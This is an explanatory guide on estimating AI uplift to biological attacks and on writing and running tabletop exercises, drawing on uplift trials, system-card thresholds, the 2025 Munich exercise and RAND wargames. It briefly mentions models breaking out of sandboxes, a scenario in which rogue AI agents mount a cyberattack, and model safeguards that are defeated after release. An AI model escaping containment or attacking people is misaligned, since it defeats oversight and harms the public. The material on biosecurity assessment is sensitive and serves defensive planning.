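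AI did not help on one benchmark, the only such case, where participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. Much of the uplift on the other benchmarks may have come from finding the right source. If so, analysts should assume less uplift in a scenario about someone who already knows the literature.

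The laboratory study was a randomised controlled trial, so chance decided who got AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They used low-risk materials on five tasks, three of which modelled the core of the work needed to produce a virus. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions. The models ran without their safety filters, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

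Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both rates were far below forecasters' expectations. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in keeping cells alive in culture (69% succeeded with AI and 55% without). It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives this as 16 of 17.) When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

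The trial was too small for its finding of "no significant difference" to show that AI had no effect. Suppose that AI raises a novice's chance of completing each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then almost doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%, or from about five people to ten in groups of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on laboratory work, but poor evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

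### Why success on screen may not carry over

The two teams used the same generation of models, so better AI cannot explain the gap between their results. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show hand technique.

Tacit knowledge does not explain all the results, though. Cell culture depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet this was the task where AI seemed to help most. The AI group did slightly worse than the controls on a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, because the models often got these wrong. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Newer models may overcome this inaccuracy even if users' manual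 skills do not improve.

The form of the tests also matters. An expert who writes a benchmark question has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory has to do both before asking a model for help, and may not recognise a wrong answer. A mistake that would lose one mark on a test can waste days in a laboratory. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone does not seem to be enough.

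*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to study. This is a serious objection for the ministry because the extremist group includes a trained biologist. A biologist needs less help than a novice but can ask better questions, so a result for novices could overstate or understate how much AI would help the biologist.

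### What developers find in their newest models

AI companies test newer models than these and involve experts in the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, defines two thresholds. A model reaches **CB-1** if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches **CB-2** if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

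Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed the first threshold but not the second. The card's summary states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section says that this is hard to establish with full confidence and that the company is being conservative. Similarly, when Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. Companies use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, and may treat a model as having passed one because they can't rule the capability out. A scenario writer would therefore be wrong to read "CB-1" as a finding that a science graduate with this model can build a weapon.

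The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from small panels. Experts worked with an unprotected version of Mythos 5.1 and rated its uplift on a scale of 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, points out that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts.

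Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise with the Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not measure uplift because no team tried the task without it.

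Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its system card on a similar exercise. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. The blogger agrees but complains that the company has not said what result would have changed its conclusion. The complaint is fair, because without knowing that result, outsiders can't tell how close a model came.

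In an earlier virology trial, AI also raised scores substantially, but the plans were poor. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the strongest AI condition. Participants who used that model still averaged 4.3 critical failures each. Most of these plans may have had no chance of working, so a scenario writer who saw only the scores might wrongly assume that AI more than doubles the chance of success.

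The user's skill affects which of an AI's errors go uncorrected. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and overstated what a design could achieve. It readily corrected itself when challenged, so users who knew what to challenge caught more of the mistakes. This is one reason to study trained people.

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. It was also one of three outside organisations that examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Scenario writers should check which danger a rating covers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity,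 which is no reason to assume the same rating for biology.

### The sceptical case

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argued that any claim that AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a robust test of that account. They found the existing studies immature, often speculative and weak in method and transparency, and concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Some of the evidence supported that conclusion, including RAND's 2024 red-team study, which found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

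The research has since improved. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two February studies the most rigorous attempts yet to move the subject from theory to measurement. One, by Zhang and colleagues, makes it hard to argue that a chatbot offers a novice little more than a search engine does, at least for work done on a computer. But the main result of the other, by Hong and colleagues, is roughly what a sceptic would have predicted for laboratory work.

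Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about risk applied to the models of 2024, and developers no longer say the same of their newest ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The complaint about method still applies, because that judgement depends heavily on a company's interpretation of its own tests. A bench trial with 2026 models would help settle the disagreement more than another benchmark would. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study as models improve.

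### What uplift studies do not measure

Trials cannot show how many people want to carry out an attack, because the participants attempt the tasks at the researchers' request. Evidence about intent comes from other sources. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes.

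Trials also provide little evidence about persistence. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and the average participant attended 37 of the 39 sessions. A clandestine group has to keep going for months or years after repeated failures, without outside encouragement, and Aum Shinrikyo, for example, repeatedly stopped and restarted its efforts.

Participants in the trial also didn't have to work in secret. They had a furnished laboratory, materials and safety officers, and the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a facility, both of which Aum had to do in secret. Neither study tested whether a chatbot might help a group hide, or whether the group's questions to it might give the group away.

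The laboratory results also don't cover the later stages of an attack, for good ethical reasons. In the ministry's tree, they apply to only one of the four branches, the chance of turning material into a working weapon. An analyst who applied the 1.42 estimate to all four branches would multiply the total risk by about four (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42), with evidence for only one of those multiplications.

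### Setting a low, middle and high assumption

Because the evidence supports a range, a scenario should carry at least three versions of the uplift assumption, each with a reason that a critic can attack. The ministry could start from its 10% chance of success at the laboratory stage without AI and consider what unfiltered help would add:

| Assumption | Chance at the laboratory stage | Reason | Chance of the whole plot over ten years |
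|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | The biologist already knows what the model can offer, or the obstacle is one that advice cannot remove | 1 in 2,000 |
| Middle | 20% | Above Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 times but within their interval, to allow for better models since 2025 | 1 in 1,000 |
| High | 43% | The whole on-screen effect carries over to the bench, at the top of Zhang and colleagues' interval | About 1 in 465 |

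For the high case, the ministry converts 10% into odds of 1 to 9, multiplies by 6.87 and converts the result back to a probability. None of these figures comes from measuring the ministry's group. The middle figure is a judgement, and someone who believes newer models have largely solved the accuracy problem could reasonably set it higher.

The ministry then has to allow for safeguards, because its group has an ordinary subscription. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains: Fable, which anyone can use and which has strong biology filters, and Mythos, for organisations that the company has approved. The expert panels and the laboratory trial used models without such filters. Let *a* be the chance that the group obtains unfiltered help, and assume that filtered help adds nothing:

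chance at the laboratory stage = (1 − *a*) × chance without AI + *a* × chance with unfiltered AI

If *a* is one in four, the middle assumption falls from 20% to 12.5% and the high one from 43% to about 18%. The value of *a* is a guess, and a company's description of its filters does not justify setting it to zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. For a model that anyone can download and run privately, *a* should be close to one.

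Before arguing further about the figures, the ministry should check whether they change its decision. If it would divide its budget in the same way under all three assumptions, it can use the middle one. It should also compare the uncertainty about uplift with the other uncertainties. The high assumption is a little over four times the low one, while each of the tree's original guesses could be three times too high or too low, a ninefold range. In this example, the ministry would probably learn more by studying how often such groups form than by refining the uplift figures.

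These assumptions go out of date quickly. The models in both February studies were more than six months old when the results appeared, and Anthropic published system cards for three new models between 1 September and 9 November 2026. Benchmarks are becoming less useful as a warning, because the newest models score far above the experts and close to one another. On the virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. A flat score on such a test is therefore not a reason to keep an old assumption.

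An assumption about a leading model can sensibly stand for up to six months before it is reviewed. The ministry should review it sooner if researchers publish a new bench trial, a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold, or a comparable model becomes free to download. Changes to safeguards need a closer look because headline figures can mislead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, two months after launch. This does not by itself justify raising *a* sharply, because the aim was to stop blocking harmless requests and the filters still barred virology and toxicology.

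## Writing the scenario and checking its numbers

The ministry now has a description of its extremist group and three assumptions about how much a chatbot would help, but it still needs a story that officials can respond to. Writing one involves six choices, best made in this order because each limits the next: the purpose, the starting point, the actor, what participants learn and when, the model of the consequences, and the decisions put to participants.

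### Six choices in order

A scenario's purpose determines how extreme its assumptions can be. In the RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) asked what equipment could keep the United States running through an exceptionally bad outbreak. They combined a near-worst-case pathogen, which kills everyone it infects, with a near-best-case response, in which the authorities act at once and the public complies fully. The researchers are not confident that such a pathogen is biologically plausible. That hardly matters for their purpose, since engineers also design bridges for heavier loads than they expect, but it would matter a great deal if someone quoted the scenario as a forecast.

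The point at which a scenario starts determines which decisions participants can consider. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy paper from Georgetown University, divides a deliberate attack into stages, from the first idea through planning, materials and laboratory work to release and spread, and lists what a government could do at each. If a script opens with patients in hospital, it is too late for most of those measures. Participants can discuss vaccines, hospital beds and who was responsible, but they cannot stop an order or follow up a tip. The ministry is deciding how to split its budget between order checks and laboratory security. Both work before an attack, so a script that opens in a hospital would not help it decide.

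Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, gives another reason to start early. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, she argues that threat assessments often overestimate how far AI lowers the barriers and underestimate the importance of tacit knowledge and the difficulty of joining the stages together. She wants assessments to cover the whole development process. But if the scenario starts early, participants may stop the plot within the hour, leaving the hospitals with nothing to practise. The writer also has to describe preparations instead of symptoms, which requires more care with sensitive detail.

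The writer next describes the actor, using the six attributes from the ministry's description. If the script opens after the attack, the writer can leave out most of them because the group has already overcome its obstacles.

Participants should learn things roughly when real officials would. In the 2020 Munich exercise, Cameron and colleagues held back the origin of the outbreak. Players first heard that travellers were dying of an unexplained influenza. Researchers then traced it to a state laboratory, whose government called the work defensive. Former employees helped to confirm a weapons programme only at the end. The players therefore spent most of the exercise arguing about an outbreak of unknown origin, and one of the organisers' main recommendations was a new international team to investigate such outbreaks. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 showed a real need for this, but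 the recommendations would probably have been different if players had known from the start who was responsible.

A consequence model turns the story into numbers, such as cases and deaths. It can be very simple. Patel and colleagues wanted to know how soon a fast-spreading disease would infect half of the 16 million or so Americans who keep food, water and power flowing. They assumed that infections double every 3.43 days, as they did in the Chinese province of Hubei after the first lockdowns of 2020:

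days = 3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79

One infection has to double about 23 times to reach eight million. The scenario's vaccine arrives 130 days after detection, which is too late. Anyone can test this conclusion by changing the doubling time. If infections double every seven days, they take about 161 days to reach eight million, and the vaccine might well arrive first. Patel and colleagues chose simple models because more elaborate ones would be harder to follow and could give a false sense of precision.

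Finally, the writer needs decisions that sensible people could disagree about and that the participants have the authority to make. For the ministry's officials, "Would you take the money for order checks out of the laboratory security budget?" is a better question than "How worried are you?"

### The Munich exercise of February 2025

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 exercise is useful to study because the organisers published both the script and the model behind it. Fourteen senior leaders and experts took part, along with two co-chairs. The full report, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), describes the purpose as exploring the risks and benefits of AI in biology and how to prevent its misuse.

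The attackers are KILL-9, an extremist group in the fictional country of Ankovia. The group is well funded, includes trained microbiologists and virologists, and has apocalyptic aims. Its members expect to survive the pandemic in a well-stocked rural compound. They use biological design tools to help engineer a virus and release it before the first move begins.

| Move | Cases | Deaths | What participants learned | What they discussed |
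|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | An outbreak has reached 13 countries, the virus shows signs of engineering, and no vaccine or treatment works | What design tools are, and their lack of safeguards |
| 2: 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic emergency, and investigators identify KILL-9 and its use of design tools | The particular risks and benefits of these tools |
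| 3: 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Vaccination begins, and an international commission investigates | How to prevent a repetition |

The organisers wanted advice on controlling design tools, a decision for the years before an attack, but they started the story after one. They addressed this in the third move by making the participants members of the commission of inquiry, who could look back and recommend controls. But by then the story had already established that the tools worked and that 60 million people were dead.

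Participants agreed that governments should act soon. They thought existing arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, lacked the expertise and speed to deal with AI. But they had little interest in creating new treaty regimes, and preferred to improve existing ones and add an international forum for discussing the risks. They also warned against broad restrictions that would hold back useful research.

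Participants disagreed about how much AI changes. The report's second finding is that AI both lowers the barrier and raises the ceiling. Some participants replied that AI cannot remove many important obstacles, such as physical access to materials and specialised equipment. Several made a similar point about tacit knowledge. One argued that states seldom lack expertise and so need AI less. The executive summary reports the finding but omits these objections. They may be the most useful part of the discussion for the ministry, because they are a reason to spend on physical checks and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives them some support.

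In the last move, the participants judged six ways to prevent misuse of design tools on effectiveness, feasibility and likely harm to science.

| Option | Participants' judgement | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access, which limits who may use the riskier tools | Moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done well | Researchers in all regions need fair access |
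| Incentives, such as grants that depend on biosecurity | Supported | Governments have most leverage within their own borders |
| Built-in screening of what a tool produces | Medium to high effectiveness, medium feasibility | The technology is immature, and one participant said current versions "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce | They may not deter determined attackers |
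| Punitive measures | Sharply divided | Countries may never agree on enforcement |
| Limits on training data | Low feasibility, and most would reject them or explore them only in narrow cases | Much of the data is already public |

These ratings give a reasonable starting list of options, but they are weak evidence that any of them works. Severance and colleagues write of "several" or "most" participants and give no vote counts. They do not report rerunning the plot with managed access in place to see whether it would have stopped KILL-9. It might not have, since many design tools are already free to download. The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Two of the fourteen came from one DNA synthesis company, and the group held up that industry's voluntary standards as a model. The group also found that developers of biological AI models can lead in making them safer, yet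 the participant list includes nobody from a leading AI company.

### Checking the Munich figures

A commissioner can check a scenario like this one with a calculator, starting with how fast cases grow. Between the first two moves, cases rise 6.6-fold in 28 days, doubling about every 10 days. Over the next 367 days, they rise about 2,400-fold, doubling every 33 days on average. Growth had to slow somewhat, because at the earlier pace the virus would have infected everyone on Earth within five months.

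The numbers could slow down like this because health services miss more cases, people become immune, or restrictions reduce contact. Missed cases can't be the reason, because according to the report's appendix the model counts every infection, including people who have no symptoms yet. Immunity can't explain much either, since even at the end only about 11% of the model's 7.9 billion people have caught the virus. That leaves restrictions such as masks and distancing, which in the model begin on day 30 and cut the number of people each infected person infects by 40%, from 2.4 to 1.44.

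The appendix also gives an incubation period of four days and a contagious period of ten. In a model of this type, the early daily growth rate *r* follows from these figures and from *R*, the number of people each case infects:

(*r* + 1/4) × (*r* + 1/10) = *R*/40

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by *r*, or about 8.5 days before the restrictions and 24 days after them. The vaccine arrives on day 400 of the model and on 14 August 2027 in the script, so day 30 must fall around 9 August 2026, just before the second move. Nearly all of the growth between the first two moves should therefore be at the faster, pre-restriction rate. The doubling time between those moves is 10 days, which is close enough to 8.5.

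The figure for the following year is harder to reproduce. Doubling every 24 days for 367 days would turn 363,333 infections into about 15 billion, twice the world's population, so immunity would have to slow the spread well before day 400. A rough calculation that allows for immunity and treats the world as one evenly mixed population gives more than three billion infections by day 400, roughly four times the published 857 million. To get close to the published figure, each infected person would have to infect about 1.3 others instead of 1.44.

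This doesn't prove that the published figure is wrong. The modellers treated six regions of the world separately, and a virus that began almost entirely in one of them would have reached fewer people by that date. But the appendix does not give the starting number of infections in each region, so a reader cannot tell whether the modelled outbreak began that way. The check also shows that a difference of about 10% in one input changes the total by billions of infections.

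The next thing to check is deaths divided by cases, which rises from 1.5% to 2.7% and then to 7.0%. A changing virus could cause this, but the virus in the model stays the same. The remaining explanations are that deaths lag behind infections and that hospitals run out of equipment. In the model, 10% of infected people become so ill that they need a ventilator. Everyone who needs one and doesn't get it dies, while 95% of those who get one survive. Even when there are enough machines, one severe patient in ten does not receive treatment. The share of infected people who eventually die therefore has a lower and an upper limit:

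- with enough ventilators: 10% × (10% + 90% × 5%) = 1.45%
- with no ventilators: 10%

The final figure of 7.0% makes sense. By then about 86 million people have become severely ill or soon will, and the world has roughly 658,000 ventilators. Each patient who gets one uses it for 28 days. Many of those infected late in the scenario have not died yet, so the death toll would rise from 60 million to at least 75 million even if nobody else caught the virus.

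The 2.7% at the second move makes less sense. It is already well above 1.45%, which implies a serious shortage of ventilators. Yet with 363,333 infections, no more than about 36,000 people could have become severely ill, and about 33,000 of them would have sought treatment. Even the region with the fewest ventilators has slightly more than 36,000. One small country could have run out, and the script does mention shortages in some countries, but the appendix describes ventilator supply only by region and doesn't mention that other patients would be using many of the machines. Perhaps the early figures came from a separate calculation. A commissioner should ask the organisers to explain them before the exercise takes place, which would probably take only a sentence.

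How much this inconsistency matters depends on what the script is used for. People discussing managed access don't need to know whether the death rate in August was 1% or 3%. If the ministry used the same script to decide how many ventilators to buy, the inconsistency would be a reason to send it back.

The word "cases" also needs checking, because Severance and colleagues describe the first 55,000 as reported, but the model's count includes mild and symptomless infections that no health service would fully detect. If doctors found only the severe tenth, officials would see 821 deaths among at most 5,471 patients, a death rate of 15% or more. They would think the outbreak was smaller and the disease far deadlier than they really were. Participants who receive the true count from the start cannot practise making decisions with misleading data.

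It also helps to ask where each input came from. The 2025 appendix cites published studies for most of the inputs that determine how fast the virus spreads. The inputs with the greatest effect on the death toll, including the 10% rate of severe illness and the date of the vaccine, are labelled "Scenario", meaning the designers chose them. This kind of choice was more open in the 2020 exercise, where a fatality rate of 3% was a direct input. Its fictional influenza infected more than two billion people and killed more than 50 million, close to the 60 million in the 2025 scenario, although the diseases were very different. A commissioner could fairly ask whether the designers of a scenario chose the death toll first. People can dispute such choices for years after an exercise, as they did with Dark Winter's transmission rate.

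Outside review can catch some of these problems. For the 2020 exercise, Cameron and colleagues list eleven experts who contributed to the scenario, and the organisers held a day-long version in Washington two months before Munich. The 2025 report credits two people at the consulting firm Deloitte with the epidemiological model but lists no outside reviewers.

### When the attack has already succeeded

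A tabletop exercise can test how people respond to a scenario, but it cannot show that the scenario is feasible or likely, because its writers assume the events in it. The first finding of the 2025 exercise is that its fictional pandemic is a "plausible, high-consequence bioterror scenario". Severance and colleagues add that, in the participants' view, the exercise demonstrated that AI tools offer technically feasible ways to engineer a pandemic pathogen. But the writers had decided beforehand that KILL-9 would have the skills, the motive and working tools, and that its virus would spread.

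Plausibility depends on motive and means, and the writers gave KILL-9 both, so plausibility was partly an assumption of the exercise as well as one of its findings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's online summary of the report goes further and calls the harmful use of these AI capabilities "a plausible near-term risk", which is a claim about the real world rather than the scenario.

The participants' opinion is still some evidence, because they were experienced people who could have called the story absurd, and they gave reasons. They compared KILL-9 with Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which in their view failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities intercepted them. If so, AI could supply much of what such groups lacked. But specialists disagree about why those groups failed, and if Bleek is right that Aum's failure had several causes, each sufficient on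 its own, better advice alone might not have saved its programme. The finding therefore depends on a disputed explanation of those failures and on the judgement of fourteen people who had just worked through a story in which the attack succeeded.

It is still reasonable to start a scenario after an attack. Shenk and colleagues also started theirs after the event, in their case an accidental release, and an exercise that tests how officials would cope has to assume that something has happened. But organisers should not report that assumption as a result. They can ask specialists who will not attend the exercise to judge beforehand how plausible each stage of the plot is, and publish those judgements separately. They can also write a version in which the plot fails and see whether participants find it less convincing. If experts think failure is more likely, organisers should state this next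 to the death toll in the after-action report.

### A scenario that ends before the attack

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach and examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies. Its authors were independent or worked at universities and research organisations. One of the emergencies concerns a model with openly released weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision.

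The scenario begins at an AI company preparing to release a powerful model. Tests show it has dangerous biological capabilities, so engineers add safeguards. Some scientists fear that users will bypass them. Others think the safeguards are sound and that an open model would help defenders more than attackers. The executives agree with the second group and publish the weights. Within months, someone finds a cheap way to defeat the safeguards, and the model makes biological weapons easier to develop. The scenario ends there and does not include an attacker, an outbreak or a death toll.

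This gives the reader different decisions to consider. The company cannot take the weights back once they are public, so the only chance to prevent the harm is before the release. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask whether the government would have heard about the scientists' doubts. An executive order at the time required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not concerns that staff noticed outside a formal test. An official who did hear of such a concern might not know whom to alert, and a senior official might not see why it mattered. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with AI company staff and a hotline whose operators can recognise this sort of emergency, which the government could quickly check with test calls.

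The early start still leaves the problem of assumed success. Wasil and colleagues stipulate that the model can develop new biological weapons and that its safeguards fail. They say that their scenarios are illustrative and aim for plausibility, not certainty, but the scenario gives readers who doubt that a model could do this no reason to change their minds. Nobody in it has to obtain materials or acquire practical skill, either. Assuming a model that would make an attack much easier is a smaller assumption than a successful attack, which the Munich writers assumed, but it still leaves out the obstacles that some of the Munich participants thought most important.

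An exercise could use the same opening but leave open whether the model is dangerous. Participants would read mixed test results, hear from both groups of scientists, and choose whether to allow the release, delay it or forbid it. The organisers would reveal what the model could do only after that choice, and in some runs it would turn out to be harmless. This would show how much evidence officials want before they restrict a model, and make them face the consequences of restricting one that posed no danger.

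The ministry can write its own script the same way. The script would open with the supplier's odd order, which may have an innocent explanation, and the plot would fail in some versions. A single page would list every number in the consequence model, each with its source or the word "invented" beside it.

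## Running the exercise and reading what players did

The ministry has a script that opens with a supplier's odd order and now needs people to play it. RAND has published a detailed account of how it runs such sessions, based on a series about crises caused by advanced AI. Girven, one of the researchers, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

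### Two hours around a table

Smith and colleagues describe the format in their report on the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States. Ten to sixteen players meet for two hours, with no preparation. They act as a committee of the president's top security officials, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate its head.

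An expert briefs the players on the first move and answers questions. The facilitator then leads them in discussing what the government should aim for, which of the options from their imaginary staffs it should choose, and what might follow. In the second move the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again. In the debrief, the facilitator asks them to judge the advice they gave in the first move. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. A notetaker records the discussion throughout.

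Cutting the debrief is probably a mistake, even when a session overruns. In a 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues asked 16 specialists what makes a good crisis exercise. Epstein, who co-authored that study, reports in *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on refereeing, that the specialists gave priority to clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing, and declined to call realism essential.

The short format suits busy officials and lets RAND repeat an exercise with many groups, but it limits depth. If the two briefings take half an hour, fourteen players share 90 minutes, or about six minutes each. That is enough time to state a view and answer an objection, but hardly enough to work out how to implement a plan.

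To find players, RAND started with officials whose offices deal with AI policy, added agencies with national security responsibilities, and then invited people recommended by other invitees or its own AI experts. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. One group had eleven current or former officials and no analysts, while another had eleven analysts and one official. A commissioner should ask for this breakdown, because a finding such as "participants wanted more intelligence" means something different when the participants are officials than when they are analysts.

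### Who decides what a move achieves

RAND's format follows a fixed script, so nobody has to decide the effects of the players' choices. The second move of Robot Insurgency reveals that rogue AI agents carried out the attack, whatever the players advised in the first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 exercise in Munich also had a fixed script. Such an exercise can show what officials would want to do, but not whether it would work. An organiser who wants choices to have consequences needs an umpire with a method for deciding them.

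If the ministry's players respond to the odd order by sending a police officer to visit the customer, the umpire must determine whether the officer discovers the plot. Under rigid adjudication, the umpire looks up the chance in a table, say 30%, and rolls dice. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire uses their own judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the table but lets the lead umpire change the result. Epstein writes that Prussian umpires began with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had turned to judgement because the rules were too slow.

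Epstein also describes a group method that the wargaming specialist Mouat recommends. Everyone writes down the odds independently, then all reveal their figures at once. The organisers record the spread and use the median, so that one extreme guess has little effect. If five experts give the police visit a 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70% chance of success, the median is again 30%. But the ministry also learns that two of the five think the visit would probably succeed, which the table could not have shown.

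Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, calls the umpire "the dominant player" because whoever rules on moves controls the reality that everyone else sees. If the ministry's umpire believes that order checks work, they will work in the game, and the ministry may conclude that they work in general. Writing down the reason for each ruling, rotating umpires and letting an outsider read the record make this bias easier to catch. Downes-Martin also thinks that organisers should treat the players' reasoning, rather than their decisions, as the main result of a game.

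### What the Viral Uplift players advised

In RAND's exercise Viral Uplift, players had to deal with a pandemic caused by an accidentally released AI-generated virus and with a race for similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran it ten times with 119 people, about twelve per group.

The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI a force multiplier or a game changer, and whether they preferred to restrict models or pursue threat actors. Two further questions mattered as well:

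- Where do the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lie? In other words, how far can a rival go before the United States should threaten it or act?
- How much scientific and commercial progress is it worth giving up for security?

The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Other proposed capabilities included monitoring the spread of such weapons and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Shenk and colleagues also propose playbooks, or plans for using these capabilities to deal with the disputed questions. The playbooks from Robot Insurgency, for example, cover what to tell the public, how to arrange international cooperation quickly, and what rules of engagement to follow against a new kind of enemy.

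A commissioner should be careful with the top ranking. Early warning of an outbreak is useful whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, so people who disagreed about that could still agree to fund it. Players also seem to ask for whatever would have helped in the crisis they have just played. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted a quick way to trace cyberattacks. In another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AI as capable as people, and an American company claims to have already built it. Girven reports that those players needed credible technical verification. Viral Uplift put its players in a pandemic, and a group that had played a plot still in preparation might have ranked police work or order checks first.

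The four questions are probably more useful than the ranking because they show what evidence could change officials' minds. Uplift trials, for instance, can help answer whether AI is a game changer. No trial can settle how much research a country should give up for security, so a ministry should not expect more studies to end that argument.

### Ten runs of one script

Ten runs of Viral Uplift show how much advice varies from group to group. Repeating the exercise adds no evidence that AI could produce such a virus, because that is a premise of the script. Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness".

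Repeating the exercise protects against drawing conclusions from one unusual group, but ten runs still leave wide uncertainty. Suppose seven of ten groups recommend restricting AI models. If they are a random sample of the groups RAND might have assembled, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such groups that would agree runs from 35% to 93%. If all ten recommend it, the true share could still be as low as 69%. With only four runs, as in Robot Insurgency, the true share could be as low as 40% even if every group agreed. Having 119 players does not narrow these ranges much, because people who have spent two hours persuading each other do not give independent opinions.

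The runs also need to be alike. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency script and options between runs to sharpen the discussion. The study behind RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* similarly ran an earlier exercise of this type, about a conflict with Iran, six times over five months in evolving versions. Revision probably improves the discussion, but if later groups are more worried than earlier ones, either the players or the new script could be the cause. The ministry could avoid this problem by revising its script during two or three trial sessions and then keeping it fixed.

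### Signs of bias in a report

An exercise can produce agreement simply because the organisers invited people who already agreed. RAND recruited partly through recommendations and sought out officials with an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable players, but it probably brings in few who think the subject is overblown. Readers should be wary of a participant list that gives ranks and employers but not opinions. A short questionnaire before the session would show what the players already thought, and repeating it afterwards would show whether the exercise changed their minds. The ministry could also run a group of only sceptics and see whether its advice differs.

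The options that organisers give players can also influence the players' advice. If the recommendations closely match those options, the players may only have been choosing from a list. Games also strongly bias players toward action, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks article on experimental wargaming. Facilitators can ask for players' own ideas before showing them any options, include doing nothing on every list, and give different groups different lists.

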